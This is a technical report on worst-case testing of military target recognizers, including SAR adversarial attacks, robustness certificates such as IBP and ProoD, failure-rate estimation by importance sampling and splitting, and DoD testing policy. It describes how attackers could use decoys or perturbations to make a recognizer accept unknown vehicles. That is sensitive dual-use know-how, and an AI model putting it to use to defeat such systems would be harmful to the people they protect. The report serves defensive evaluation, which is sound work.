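Shaya also tested recognizers on vehicles imaged at depression angles missing from the training data. With the amount of training data fixed, accuracy on ATRNet-STAR averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Steep angles were the hardest, which Shaya suggests may be due to changes in shadows, layover and the strongest reflections. Shadows alone can't be the reason, because their length changes most at shallow angles, but layover does change fastest at steep angles.

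A more realistic test trained the network on images of 30 types at the test angle, but on images of the other ten only from 45° away. The network named those ten correctly 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it had no training images of any type at the test angle. It labelled 89.5% of the images of the ten types as one of the other 30, whereas random guessing would do so 75% of the time. The network seems to have learned that any image from that angle must show one of the 30 types it was trained on at that angle.

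These ten types were known vehicles in unfamiliar views. Shaya held out the views and didn't search for the worst ones. Shaya describes the errors as confident, but the experiment counted labels and applied no rejection threshold, so a fielded system might have rejected some of them for low scores. An unknown vehicle has no training images at any angle, and the same shortcut could still lead a recognizer to label it as a known type.

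Shaya proposes that the system send an image to an analyst when even the closest reference image of a candidate type was taken from too different an angle. This takes little extra work, because the radar's viewing angle is always available. It won't help with an unknown vehicle that resembles a type with a complete set of reference images.

### Pixel changes and changes in the radar return

The attacks described for photographs also work on radar images, where a pixel change is even harder to interpret. Each pixel combines many echoes, and a real change to an object alters many pixels together in a way that depends on the viewing angle.

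In *Adversarial ML Radar Literature*, Majumder (2024) describes attacks that add adversarial noise to finished images in MSTAR and to the phase history in CVDome, a set of simulated civilian vehicles. The phase history is the record of echoes from which a computer forms the image. Noise added there is introduced closer to the sensor, but the altered echoes need not match those of any real object. Both attacks started from known vehicles. The dissertation reports that training on such worst-case noise also made recognizers more robust to other kinds of noise and to unfamiliar operating conditions.

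*SRAW-Attack* (2026) has the same focus. It alters finished images and warns that a network can look robust because it relies on the background instead of the target. Given Shaya's results, a buyer who is told that a radar recognizer resists attack should ask for a background-only test.

Other studies model changes that could arise in the radar return. The 2022 scattering-model study does this for MSTAR vehicles, and *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) does it with fully simulated images of the same vehicle types. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulate attacks meant to keep working as the viewing angle changes, a much stricter requirement than fooling the recognizer in one image. The attenuation-patch paper instead considers electronic interference with a target-detection system.

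*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) notes that SAR classifiers are vulnerable to both pixel attacks and attacks based on radar physics. It argues that randomized smoothing, a certified defense, is poorly suited to physics-based attacks because its guarantee covers pixel noise. The paper instead combines the classifier's predictions across several synthesized views of the target. This was more accurate than randomized smoothing both with and without an attack.

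In these physical studies, researchers start with known targets and try to make a system miss or mislabel them. The results are good evidence that robustness to pixel noise isn't enough, but they provide little evidence of how easily an unknown vehicle could pass as a known one. The photographic tests by Enevoldsen and colleagues suggest that this may be easier.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies took a finished radar recognizer and searched for unknown vehicles, or views of them, that it accepts as known. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of SAR ATR via GANs and Deep Learning*, a review by Arun, Soni and Raj (2026), may describe an exception. It states that a hybrid detector cut false positives on MSTAR by 18% under a 40-step gradient attack. But the review cites no source for the figure, so it is weak evidence that anyone has run such a search.

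Researchers could do a simple version of this search with existing data. The MSTAR dataset shows its vehicles from all sides, and the 274 standard test images of the bulldozer are about 1.3° apart on average. Suppose a recognizer that was not trained on bulldozers accepts 14 of these images, or 5%. If the 14 are scattered around the circle, a second image from a slightly different direction will usually correct the mistake. If they are all adjacent, they cover a sector of about 18°, and a drone that approaches within that sector may make the same mistake in every image. The false acceptance rate is 5% in both cases, so testers should plot the acceptance score against the viewing direction for each held-out vehicle.

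The full experiment needs a radar simulator and 3D models of vehicles that the recognizer doesn't know. Testers could first use SAMPLE's paired images to check how far to trust simulated scores. With the recognizer's threshold fixed, they would then search over vehicle type, viewing angle, background and ordinary variation such as a turned turret. They would record the highest-scoring cases with a real radar, along with randomly chosen views of the same vehicles. If the recognizer accepts the random views about as often as the selected ones, the search has added little to an ordinary holdout test on those vehicles. If it accepts far more of the selected views, the search has found a weakness that the average acceptance rate didn't reveal and that an opponent could also find.

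## From found failures to bounds and failure rates

A search over views of an unknown vehicle might find one image that the recognizer accepts with a score of 0.84, while a holdout test of the same recognizer might produce no false acceptances in 300 images. These results don't contradict each other, and neither measures how often the recognizer fails in use.

### Lower and upper bounds

The best score a search finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum, M. With a threshold of 0.78, the image that scored 0.84 proves that a false acceptance exists. If the best image had scored 0.70, M could still have been 0.99.

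A certificate gives an upper bound on M. If the bound is 0.75, no input in the region can be a false acceptance. A bound of 0.95 doesn't settle whether the region contains one, because M may be far below the bound.

Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, note that only exhaustive testing can prove that a program has no faults. A search that finds no false acceptance is still some evidence that none exists, and this evidence is stronger if the search was more likely to find one that did exist. Suppose testers initially think there is a 50% probability that a false acceptance exists. If their search had a 90% chance of finding an existing one, finding none lowers that probability to 9%. If the search had only a 30% chance, the probability falls to 41%. Testers can estimate this detection rate by running the search on recognizers with known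 failures, but known failures are probably easier to find than unknown ones.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a fast way to compute a certificate for a neural network. Instead of sending one image through the network, it sends a range for every pixel and works out a range for every neuron. For a layer with weights W and constants b, the rule is

upper = ReLU(W₊ · previous upper + W₋ · previous lower + b)

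lower = ReLU(W₊ · previous lower + W₋ · previous upper + b)

W₊ contains only the positive weights and W₋ only the negative ones. A neuron's value is highest when the inputs with positive weights are high and those with negative weights are low.

Take an image with two pixels, x_1 = 0.5 and x_2 = 0.4, and a recognizer that accepts it if z is at least 0:

h_1 = ReLU(2x_1 − x_2)

h_2 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2)

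z = 2h_1 − h_2 − 1

For the original image, h_1 is 0.6, h_2 is 0.9 and z is −0.7, so the recognizer rejects it. Each pixel may now change by up to 0.1.

1. The first pixel ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.3 to 0.5.
2. The highest h_1 is 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9, and the lowest is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3.
3. The highest h_2 is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and the lowest is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.
4. z is therefore at most 2 × 0.9 − 0.7 − 1 = 0.1.

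The limit of 0.1 is above the threshold, so IBP can't rule out a false acceptance, even though the true maximum of z is −0.1 and none exists. IBP's limit is too high because it combines a value of h_1 that requires the first pixel to be 0.6 with a value of h_2 that requires it to be 0.4. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, the limit is −0.3 and the certificate succeeds. IBP can certify this image for budgets up to about 0.087, while the smallest change that causes a false acceptance is about 0.117.

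The slack usually builds up from layer to layer, so IBP rarely proves anything useful about a deep network unless developers trained it to keep the limits tight.

### GOOD and ProoD

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) presents GOOD, a training method that yields guaranteed upper bounds on a classifier's confidence in unknown images. GOOD uses interval bound propagation to calculate how far any class's logit could rise above any other's when the pixels of an unknown training image change within the budget. Training then lowers these bounds. If no class can lead any other by more than 1, for example, a ten-class softmax can't be more than about 23% confident in any class. The lowest possible confidence in the top class is 10%. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, GOOD guaranteed a confidence below 22.7% for every CIFAR-10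 class under any pixel changes of up to 0.01.

The training unknowns included some images of known classes, and forcing low confidence on those also lowered confidence in real known objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained versions with the worst-case limit applied only to the easiest part of each batch of unknowns. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the known classes, CIFAR-100 as the unknowns and a budget of 0.01. The guaranteed figure uses the certified limit as each unknown image's score.

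| Training | No attack | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| ACET | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GOOD, limit on the easiest 80% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD, limit on all | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

The true worst-case AUROC lies between the last two columns. For ACET, it could be from 0% to 74.5%. When Meinke and colleagues later retrained ACET with another network and other training unknowns, their attack cut its AUROC on the same pair of datasets to 4.0%. This range can be wide even with a certificate. A GOOD network trained on handwritten digits separated them from letters with an AUROC of 99.0%, but with a large budget of 0.3, its worst-case AUROC lay between 3.3% and 53.8%.

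GOOD needs a fairly shallow network, because the limits become too loose in a deep one. The version in the table's third row classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas the deeper networks that Meinke and colleagues used reached about 95%. Their own method, ProoD, avoids this cost by certifying only a small separate network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability d(x) that an image shows a known object. The system's probability for class y is

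p(y | x) = d(x) · c(y | x) + (1 − d(x)) / K

Here c is an ordinary classifier of any design and K is the number of classes. Since c can't exceed 1, the confidence can't exceed d(x) + (1 − d(x)) / K. If there are ten classes and IBP proves that d stays below 0.3 near an image of an ambulance, the confidence there stays below 0.37 even if an attacker fully controls the classifier's output.

ProoD matched Outlier Exposure's accuracy of 95.0% on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC for separating house numbers from the known classes was 98.3% without an attack and guaranteed to be at least 53.3% under attack. With nine groups of animals from ImageNet as the known classes and aircraft as the unknowns, the figures were 99.8% and 67.4%. On every set of unknowns, the attacks lowered the AUROC to within 1.4 percentage points of the guarantee, so a stronger search could have lowered it by at most another 1.4 points.

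A guaranteed AUROC of 53.3% is still only slightly better than guessing. ProoD also can't give a buyer a guaranteed false acceptance rate at a fixed threshold. Meinke and colleagues report that no current method, including theirs, could prove a useful limit on the false positive rate under attack. The certificates cover only small pixel changes to particular images, so a certificate for one photograph of an ambulance doesn't cover a photograph of the same ambulance from another angle, or one of a bulldozer.

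Recent certificates cover other properties. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) certifies that a classifier's label won't change within a given distance of an input. The method averages the classifier's outputs over many noisy runs, so its certificate holds only with a stated probability. By contrast, Stoica and colleagues describe the protection that ROSS gets from noisy copies as empirical.

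A system can stay within its certified limit and still fail in a way the certificate doesn't cover. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests WARDEN, a detector that keeps learning from the unknowns it encounters and has a certified limit on false alarms. An attacker moved the features of unknown inputs toward those of known ones. The false alarm rate stayed within its limit at every attack strength, but the share of unknowns that WARDEN caught fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

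### No failures in 300 trials

A holdout test can limit an average failure rate without any certificate, if its images are independent random draws from the operational distribution. If the true false acceptance rate is r, the probability of no false acceptances in n images is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 images, the limit is 0.99%. Statisticians often use the approximation 3/n, the rule of three, which gives 1%.

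Testers rarely have 300 independent images. Suppose they photographed each of ten vehicle types 30 times, and the recognizer treats all pictures of a type alike. Once it has rejected one picture of a bulldozer, the other 29 add no information. The effective sample is ten, and the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. If the ten types are a random sample of the unknown types the recognizer will meet, it might still accept up to about a quarter of them.

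Most cases lie between these two extremes. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where m is the number of images per type and ρ is the correlation between results for two images of the same type. With ρ = 0.2, the 300 images are worth about 44 independent ones, and the limit is 6.6%. A test with no failures can't reveal ρ, since every result is the same. Testers would have to estimate it from a test in which the recognizer did make errors. They would learn more from one photograph of each of 300 types than from 30 photographs of each of ten.

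This kind of test can't practically show that a failure rate is very low. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues describe a self-driving car for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million crash-free miles. They point out that the manufacturer would need to drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that the car is worth deploying. By the rule of three, 95% confidence would require 300 million miles without a crash.

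### Why a search success rate is not a failure rate

In the earlier rendered example, the recognizer accepted the ambulance in about 1% of views, all close to one bearing and one downward angle. A hill climb from random starting views might reach that region in 60 of 100 attempts if allowed 40 steps per attempt, and in 15 of 100 if allowed five. The search success rate therefore depends on the step limit, even when the recognizer stays the same.

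The failure rate in use depends on where drones fly. If every view is equally likely, it is 1%. If roads and flight rules mean that only one view in 10,000 comes from the accepted region, it is 0.01%. A search's success rate does not measure this, because it is averaged over the places where the search ends rather than over the views that occur in use.

Testers can't convert the failures an optimizer finds into a failure rate, because there is usually no formula for the probability that a hill climb ends at a given view. But they can use those failures to decide where to look, then draw new samples from a known distribution.

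### Importance sampling

The standard method for this is importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in use, and q(x) its probability in the test. Let c(x) be 1 for a false acceptance and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate is

(1/n) · sum over the n test inputs of c(x_i) · p(x_i) / q(x_i)

If a view is 500 times as common in the test as in use, each false acceptance for that view counts as 1/500 of a failure.

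Suppose the recognizer falsely accepts the ambulance in one view in 10,000. A test with 1,000 random views has a 90% chance of missing this failure completely. But an earlier search found false acceptances when the ambulance was in haze and facing the camera at an angle, and flight records show that one view in 1,000 has this combination. The testers draw 500 views at random and 500 from the suspect combination, where the recognizer accepts one in ten. They find about 50 false acceptances. Each has a weight of about 0.002, so the estimate is

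50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001

The typical random error is about 14% of the estimate. Ordinary random testing would need about 500,000 views to do as well.

The 500 random views give only weak protection against failures that nobody suspected. Suppose the recognizer also accepts one view in 2,000 for some unrelated reason. The random views have a 78% chance of missing all of these, and the testers would then report a rate of 0.0001 when the true rate is 0.0006. A single hit would have a weight of about 2 and add 0.002 to the estimate, making it more than three times the true rate. The estimates are correct on average, but the estimate from a single test can be badly wrong if the steering has missed an important kind of failure.

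### Learning from weaker versions

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested this approach on two simulated agents. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. The final humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 attempts, far too rarely for anyone to learn from its failures alone.

Uesato and colleagues instead learned from failures already recorded during training, when weaker versions of the agent failed often. They trained a network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. To search for a failure, they drew many random starts and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability. To estimate the failure rate, they kept each random start with a probability that rose with the prediction, ran the agent on those they kept, and reweighted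 the results to correct for the uneven selection. In theory, the estimate's random error is smallest when the probability of keeping a start is proportional to the square root of its true failure probability.

| | Random testing | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: median attempts to find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid: median attempts to find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving: attempts to estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
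| Humanoid: attempts to estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

An estimate was good enough if it fell within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. For the humanoid, guidance made finding a failure about 3,100 times more efficient, but estimating the failure rate only 34 times more efficient. An estimate has to cover every kind of failure that contributes much to the total rate, while a search can stop at the first failure.

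The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. If the predictor underestimates the probability of failure from some starting conditions, the estimated failure rate will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests, which at most doubles the number of tests, and using the random estimate if the random tests find several failures.

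To use the method on a target recognizer, a buyer would need the supplier to provide earlier versions of the network, or at least those versions' results on unknown objects. The researchers also had a great advantage with the simulated agents, because they had defined the distribution of starting conditions themselves.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. It doesn't require weaker versions of the recognizer, but it does require a score that measures how close each input is to causing a failure. The recognizer's acceptance score can be used for this. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted the method to neural networks.

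1. Draw 1,000 scenes from the operational distribution and score them.
2. Find the score that the top 10% reach. This is the first level.
3. Discard the other 900 scenes and copy the top 100 until there are 1,000 again.
4. Make many small random changes to each copy. Undo any change that takes its score below the level, and make changes toward rarer scenes less often, so that the scenes keep their natural proportions.
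5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches the recognizer's threshold, then multiply the shares.

With a threshold of 0.78, the rounds might go as follows.

| Round | Level | Share of scenes that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.74 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.78 | 40% |

The product is 0.00004, or one in 25,000. Each round only has to estimate a share of 10% or more, which is easy with 1,000 scenes. The changes in step 4 also require running the recognizer, so the total is much more than 5,000 queries. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes splitting as a way to approximate the best distribution for importance sampling without choosing a formula for it. This helps when there are many settings to vary.

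Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of the 500 properties they used could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, while random sampling missed eight of them even with ten billion draws per property. A typical run took about three seconds with splitting and three minutes with random sampling. Splitting also agreed with random sampling on an image classifier with about two million parameters, wherever failures were common enough for random sampling to measure.

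If no failure exists, the levels keep rising without reaching the threshold. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. This zero is a statistical result and does not prove that no failure exists. They warn that the method may not suit a problem with an adversary, because the inputs the adversary wants may be less probable than the minimum or have zero probability under the chosen distribution.

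### Between the average and the worst case

Some researchers have proposed measures that give extra weight to bad cases without depending entirely on the single worst one. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use

(average of loss^q)^(1/q)

When q is 1, this measure is the ordinary average. As q grows, the largest losses count for more, and the measure approaches the worst case. Suppose the loss is the acceptance score, and an unknown vehicle scores 0.1 in 99 views and 0.9 in one. The measure is then 0.11 at q = 1, 0.57 at q = 10 and 0.86 at q = 100.

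The choice of q can change which network looks better. Rice and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks under pixel changes of up to 0.03, using classification loss on known objects.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Worst case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| On perturbed images | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

The ordinary network is better on average and worse in every other column. The figures for high values of q are hard to measure because random draws rarely hit the large losses that matter most. With 500 random draws per image, the figure for the ordinary network at q = 1,000 was 1.22 instead of 4.99. Rice and colleagues got the higher figures with a sampling method that moves gradually toward high-loss changes, much as splitting does.

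A given q is also hard to interpret in practice. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) make this criticism in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats it. Robey and colleagues instead ignore a fixed share ρ of the possible changes to an input and take the worst of the rest. For the vehicle with one bad view in 100, the measure is 0.1 if ρ is 1% and 0.9 if ρ is 0.5%.

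A buyer could state this as a readable requirement, such as "for each unknown vehicle, the recognizer may accept at most 1% of views". Robey and colleagues think a few rare changes cause most of the loss in ordinary performance from worst-case training, so ignoring those changes should reduce the loss. That makes sense for haze or camera shake, but less sense for anything an opponent controls, because an opponent who learns about the ignored 1% can try to present those views.

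### When looking for faults makes a product less reliable

Finding more failures doesn't always lead to a better product. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares two ways of testing ordinary software. Debug testing looks for faults where testers expect them, and operational testing draws inputs at random from the distribution expected in use. Earlier studies had mostly compared methods by how likely they were to find a failure, but Frankl and colleagues compared them by how often the software would still fail in use after developers had fixed everything the tests found.

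They found that no method is best in general. When a program has one group of failing inputs, the results are much like those of the earlier studies. When it has several, the method that finds failures most readily can leave the software less reliable than another method would, because it may find mostly failures that hardly ever occur in use.

Suppose a recognizer has two faults. The common fault affects 1% of unknown objects in use, and the rare one affects 0.01%. Suppose also that a worst-case search has a 10% chance of finding the common fault and a 90% chance of finding the rare one. A test on 100 images of unknown objects, drawn at random from those met in use, would have a 63% chance of finding the common fault and a 1% chance of finding the rare one.

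| | Worst-case search | Random test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding at least one fault | 91% | 64% |
| Expected failure rate after repairs | 0.90% | 0.38% |

The search is more likely to find something, but it leaves a recognizer that fails more than twice as often. If the search had a 90% chance of finding the common fault, the expected failure rate would be 0.10%, making the search the better choice. Debug testing therefore depends on testers guessing well where the important faults are, and operational testing depends on knowing accurately how the recognizer will be used.

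An opponent can reverse the result, because the random test was efficient only for the conditions that held before the opponent acted. Suppose an opponent finds the rare fault, if it remains, and exploits it with decoys that make up 5% of the unknown objects in use. The expected failure rate is then 1.4% after the search and 5.3% after the random test.

Frankl and colleagues assumed that each repair removes a group of failures and adds no new ones. Retraining a recognizer is less reliable than that, since in the pose experiments described earlier it fixed most errors on the training objects but few on new objects from the same classes. Frankl and colleagues' model also ranks faults only by how often they cause failures. They suggest applying it separately to failures of different severity, so a buyer could analyze objects mistaken for missile launchers apart from those mistaken for trucks.

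### The missing operational distribution

Importance sampling and multilevel splitting both require the tester to know how often each input occurs in use. This is realistic for some conditions, because flight logs record range and viewing angle, and weather records show how often there is haze. But nobody has a list of all the unknown objects the system might encounter, let alone how often it will encounter each one.

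Meinke and colleagues faced a simple version of this problem with ProoD. They trained the discriminator as if half of all images showed unknown objects, then shifted its output to reflect rarer unknowns. The shift they chose for CIFAR-10 corresponds to about 20 known objects for every unknown one, and the shift for CIFAR-100 to about 150. They had no real frequencies to use, so they picked the shifts that gave the best results on their training unknowns.

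As in a holdout test, the result depends heavily on the mix of unknown objects. For example, under natural conditions, a recognizer might accept 0.1% of views of bulldozers, 2% of views of ambulances and 40% of views of a certain decoy.

| Bulldozers | Ambulances | Decoys | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.33% |
| 72% | 8% | 20% | 8.2% |

The rate rises 25-fold because an opponent builds more of the decoys that work. The operational distribution therefore depends partly on the recognizer's weaknesses, and records from past operations can't solve this problem.

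Testers can separate the opponent's choices from natural variation. For each unknown object, they can estimate the acceptance rate over natural variation in weather, range and light, using importance sampling or splitting where failures are rare. They can then report each object's rate and the highest rate, instead of combining the rates with invented weights. In the example, the highest rate is 40%, and no mix of these three objects can exceed it as long as the conditions stay natural. If an opponent can also control the viewing angle, for instance by parking decoys along a known flight path, testers should use the worst angle instead of averaging over angles.

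## Using worst-case search in acquisition decisions

A US military buyer can run a worst-case search during developmental or operational testing. In developmental testing, engineers and government testers look for problems while the supplier can still fix them, often in a laboratory or simulator. In operational testing, troops use the system in realistic conditions, and testers from outside the program judge whether it is effective and suitable for its mission. A worst-case search fits developmental testing best, because the search takes many queries and finds failures the supplier can study. But the acceptance decision also depends on operational testing, which has its own rules.

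### What US guidance asks for

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, possibly with different methods. The main reason is that designed experiments, the usual way to plan a test, can miss abrupt changes in performance. Testers measure the system at planned points and fit a smooth curve to estimate its performance between those points. This works only if the response is continuous and the scatter at the tested points indicates the likely error elsewhere.

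Suppose a recognizer gives an ambulance scores of 0.20, 0.22, 0.21 and 0.23 at ranges of 1, 2, 3 and 4 km. A line fitted to these scores predicts about 0.22 at 2.5 km, but the score there could still be 0.85, even though the four measurements vary so little.

Aircraft engineers know from physics to expect sudden changes near the speed of sound, so they can add test points there. According to the guidebook, there is usually no such theory for a learned model, and the regions where it performs badly may be scattered across ordinary conditions. The guidebook therefore suggests search-based adversarial testing, which uses each result to help choose the next input.

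The guidebook is only advice, but the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets requirements for operational testing and for live-fire testing, which covers survivability and lethality. Testers must keep an independent test set that they never share with the developers. The set must have no instances in common with the developers' data and must include out-of-distribution samples.

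This is a holdout test, and the wording leaves two gaps. A new photograph of a bulldozer counts as a new instance even if the developers trained on other photographs of bulldozers. The stated purpose of the out-of-distribution samples is to show robustness to changing conditions, so pictures of known tanks in snow might satisfy the rule. A buyer who cares about false acceptances should also require unknown objects from classes the developers never used.

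The manual's rules for live-fire testing come closer to worst-case search. Tests must include "evasion", meaning deliberate attempts to deceive the AI system. A decoy that the recognizer accepts as a missile launcher would fit this definition. But the manual doesn't specify how hard testers must try, so trying three decoys in an afternoon could comply. The manual also excludes generative AI for now, so it may not cover a recognizer built on a model that answers questions about pictures.

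In the Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, "adversarial testing" mostly means simulating enemy forces and observing how the system copes. The guidebook acknowledges that the simulated enemy may not behave like a real one, that the infrastructure and staff are expensive, and that repeated trials wear out equipment. A drone could do well in these exercises without anyone having searched for unknown objects that its recognizer accepts as known. The guidebook's advice on boundary testing, described earlier, is closer to worst-case search. A contract that requires "adversarial testing" should therefore define the term.

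Autonomous weapons undergo a further review before formal development begins. According to the February 2025 guidebook, reviewers must verify that the design accounts for the risk to non-targets and that the test plans cover realistic conditions, including possible action by an adversary. False acceptances are relevant to both requirements.

Allied guidance is more general. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, call for testing safety, security and robustness throughout a system's life, but don't prescribe a method. The British Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936 (2024), concentrates on who is responsible for AI risks and how projects should manage them. Measuring average and worst-case performance separately would be compatible with NATO's principles, but an allied buyer would probably have to write that requirement into the contract.

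### The documents remain, with fewer people to apply them

The Trump administration has rebranded the Department of Defense as the Department of War, but the main testing documents remain in place. In July 2026, the department's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still included Manual 5000.101, with no recorded changes. In September, the department still listed its instructions on operational testing (5000.98) and on accrediting simulations (5000.61). Buyers should check for newer versions, because the department told GAO, Congress's auditor, that it planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of 2026.

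The larger change is in staffing. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the armed services' tests. The stated reason in the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), was that redundant functions were slowing the delivery of weapons. The order cut the office's staff from 94 to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

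GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office's authorized civilian positions rose from 30 in June 2025 to 45 in January 2026, a partial recovery. The number of programs it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, for several reasons. GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the office had removed all its public reports from its website.

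These cuts probably affect worst-case search more than holdout tests. Once a holdout set exists, a less experienced team can run the test and get the same result. A search depends much more on the skill of the team, and a reviewer needs similar skill to notice that an optimizer got stuck. A program outside the office's oversight still has to follow Manual 5000.101, but it no longer needs the office to approve its test plans.

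Some testing requirements may also be easier to waive now. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a Barrier Removal Board, created in January 2026, that can waive those not required by law. The law requires operational testing of major weapons, but the rule about withheld test sets comes from department policy, so the board could probably waive it. The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions, GAO finds* (Oliverio, 2026). A buyer who wants a worst-case search should therefore require it in the contract instead of relying on an oversight office to ask for it.

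### Access to the model

A white-box search needs the recognizer's weights, which a supplier may regard as a trade secret. The buyer should secure access to them before signing the contract, because the supplier has little reason to grant it afterward.

Under Manual 5000.101, test organizations help the program manager plan contract terms that give access to the model's architecture, trained parameters, data and training settings. The program manager must also ensure that the test team receives the trained models and the data rights it needs. However, the stated purpose of the contractual access is to evaluate the developer's own performance results, so a supplier could argue that it doesn't cover months of searching for new failures.

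The contract should give testers the right to run as many queries as they need, see acceptance scores and the threshold as well as labels, compute gradients, and keep the inputs they find to reuse on later versions of the recognizer. If the supplier won't release the weights, testers could run the search on the supplier's computers under supervision. Access to labels alone is much less useful, because testers then can't tell whether a search is making progress until the recognizer accepts something.

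Testers who have the recognizer's weights know more about it than most opponents, at least until an opponent captures a drone. A buyer can learn more by running two searches, one with full access and one with the access a likely opponent would have. If only the full-access search finds unknown inputs that the recognizer accepts as known, protecting the model from theft or capture may matter as much as improving it.

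### Simulators and software

According to the Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook, all the tools for automated adversarial testing assume that testers have an accredited simulator. Accreditation is the official decision that a simulator is good enough for a stated purpose. Verification checks that the simulator works as its designers intended, and validation compares it with reality.

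A thermal simulator accredited for training gunners may reproduce ordinary vehicles well but make mistakes at odd angles or with unusual materials, and a search could exploit those mistakes. Accreditation for a search should therefore cover the whole feasible set and include a comparison of the recognizer's scores on real and simulated images. A buyer without a suitable simulator can begin by searching archived photographs.

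The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has sponsored the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a free suite of software mainly for testing image classifiers and object detectors. Its HEART tool runs adversarial attacks, NRTK alters images to imitate changes in the sensor or the weather, and DataEval checks datasets for problems such as duplicate images. A shared interface, MAITE, lets testers use the tools together.

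Testers could build a simple search for false acceptances from these parts. They could start with photographs of unknown vehicles, use NRTK to vary the blur and haze, and keep the settings that raise the acceptance score most. They would have to write the search objective themselves if an attack tool aims only to change the predicted label. They would also have to supply the photographs and decide for themselves whether each vehicle belongs to a known class, which may take longer than the search.

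In January 2026, the department placed its digital and AI office under its chief technology officer, as MeriTalk reported. A program that plans to depend on JATIC for several years should check who will maintain it.

### Retesting after the supplier retrains

When testers find a failure, the supplier usually adds it to the training data. The recognizer may improve, but testers can no longer use that failure to measure how well it handles inputs it hasn't trained on. If the recognizer now rejects the 30 images the supplier received, it may have learned little beyond those 30, much as in the earlier pose experiments.

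A new search is necessary after retraining because retraining also changes the scores of inputs outside the new training data. The retrained recognizer may give high scores to different unknown inputs than the old one did, and only a search that uses the retrained recognizer's responses is likely to find them.

Suppose 100 search attempts produce 60 valid false acceptances, which testers group into 40 distinct failures. They give the supplier 30 of these failures and withhold the other 10. After the supplier retrains the recognizer, the testers get these results.

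| Test of the retrained recognizer | False acceptances |
|---|---|
| The 30 failures given to the supplier | 0 of 30 |
| The 10 withheld failures | 3 of 10 |
| A fresh search with the same effort | 50 of 100 attempts |

The supplier could accurately report that it had fixed every failure it was shown, but an opponent who searched the new version would do nearly as well as before.

Even the withheld failures make the improvement look too large. Testers selected them because the old version accepted them, so almost any new version would probably reject a few. The supplier could measure this effect by retraining the recognizer on its original data from a different random start. If that version also accepts only three of the ten, the withheld failures provide no evidence that training on the other 30 helped.

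The fresh search should have the same feasible set and query budget as the first, but new starting points and preferably one method that the supplier hasn't seen. Testers should also repeat the ordinary holdout test and check how many known vehicles the recognizer still accepts, because training it to reject an unfamiliar truck may cause it to reject some real targets.

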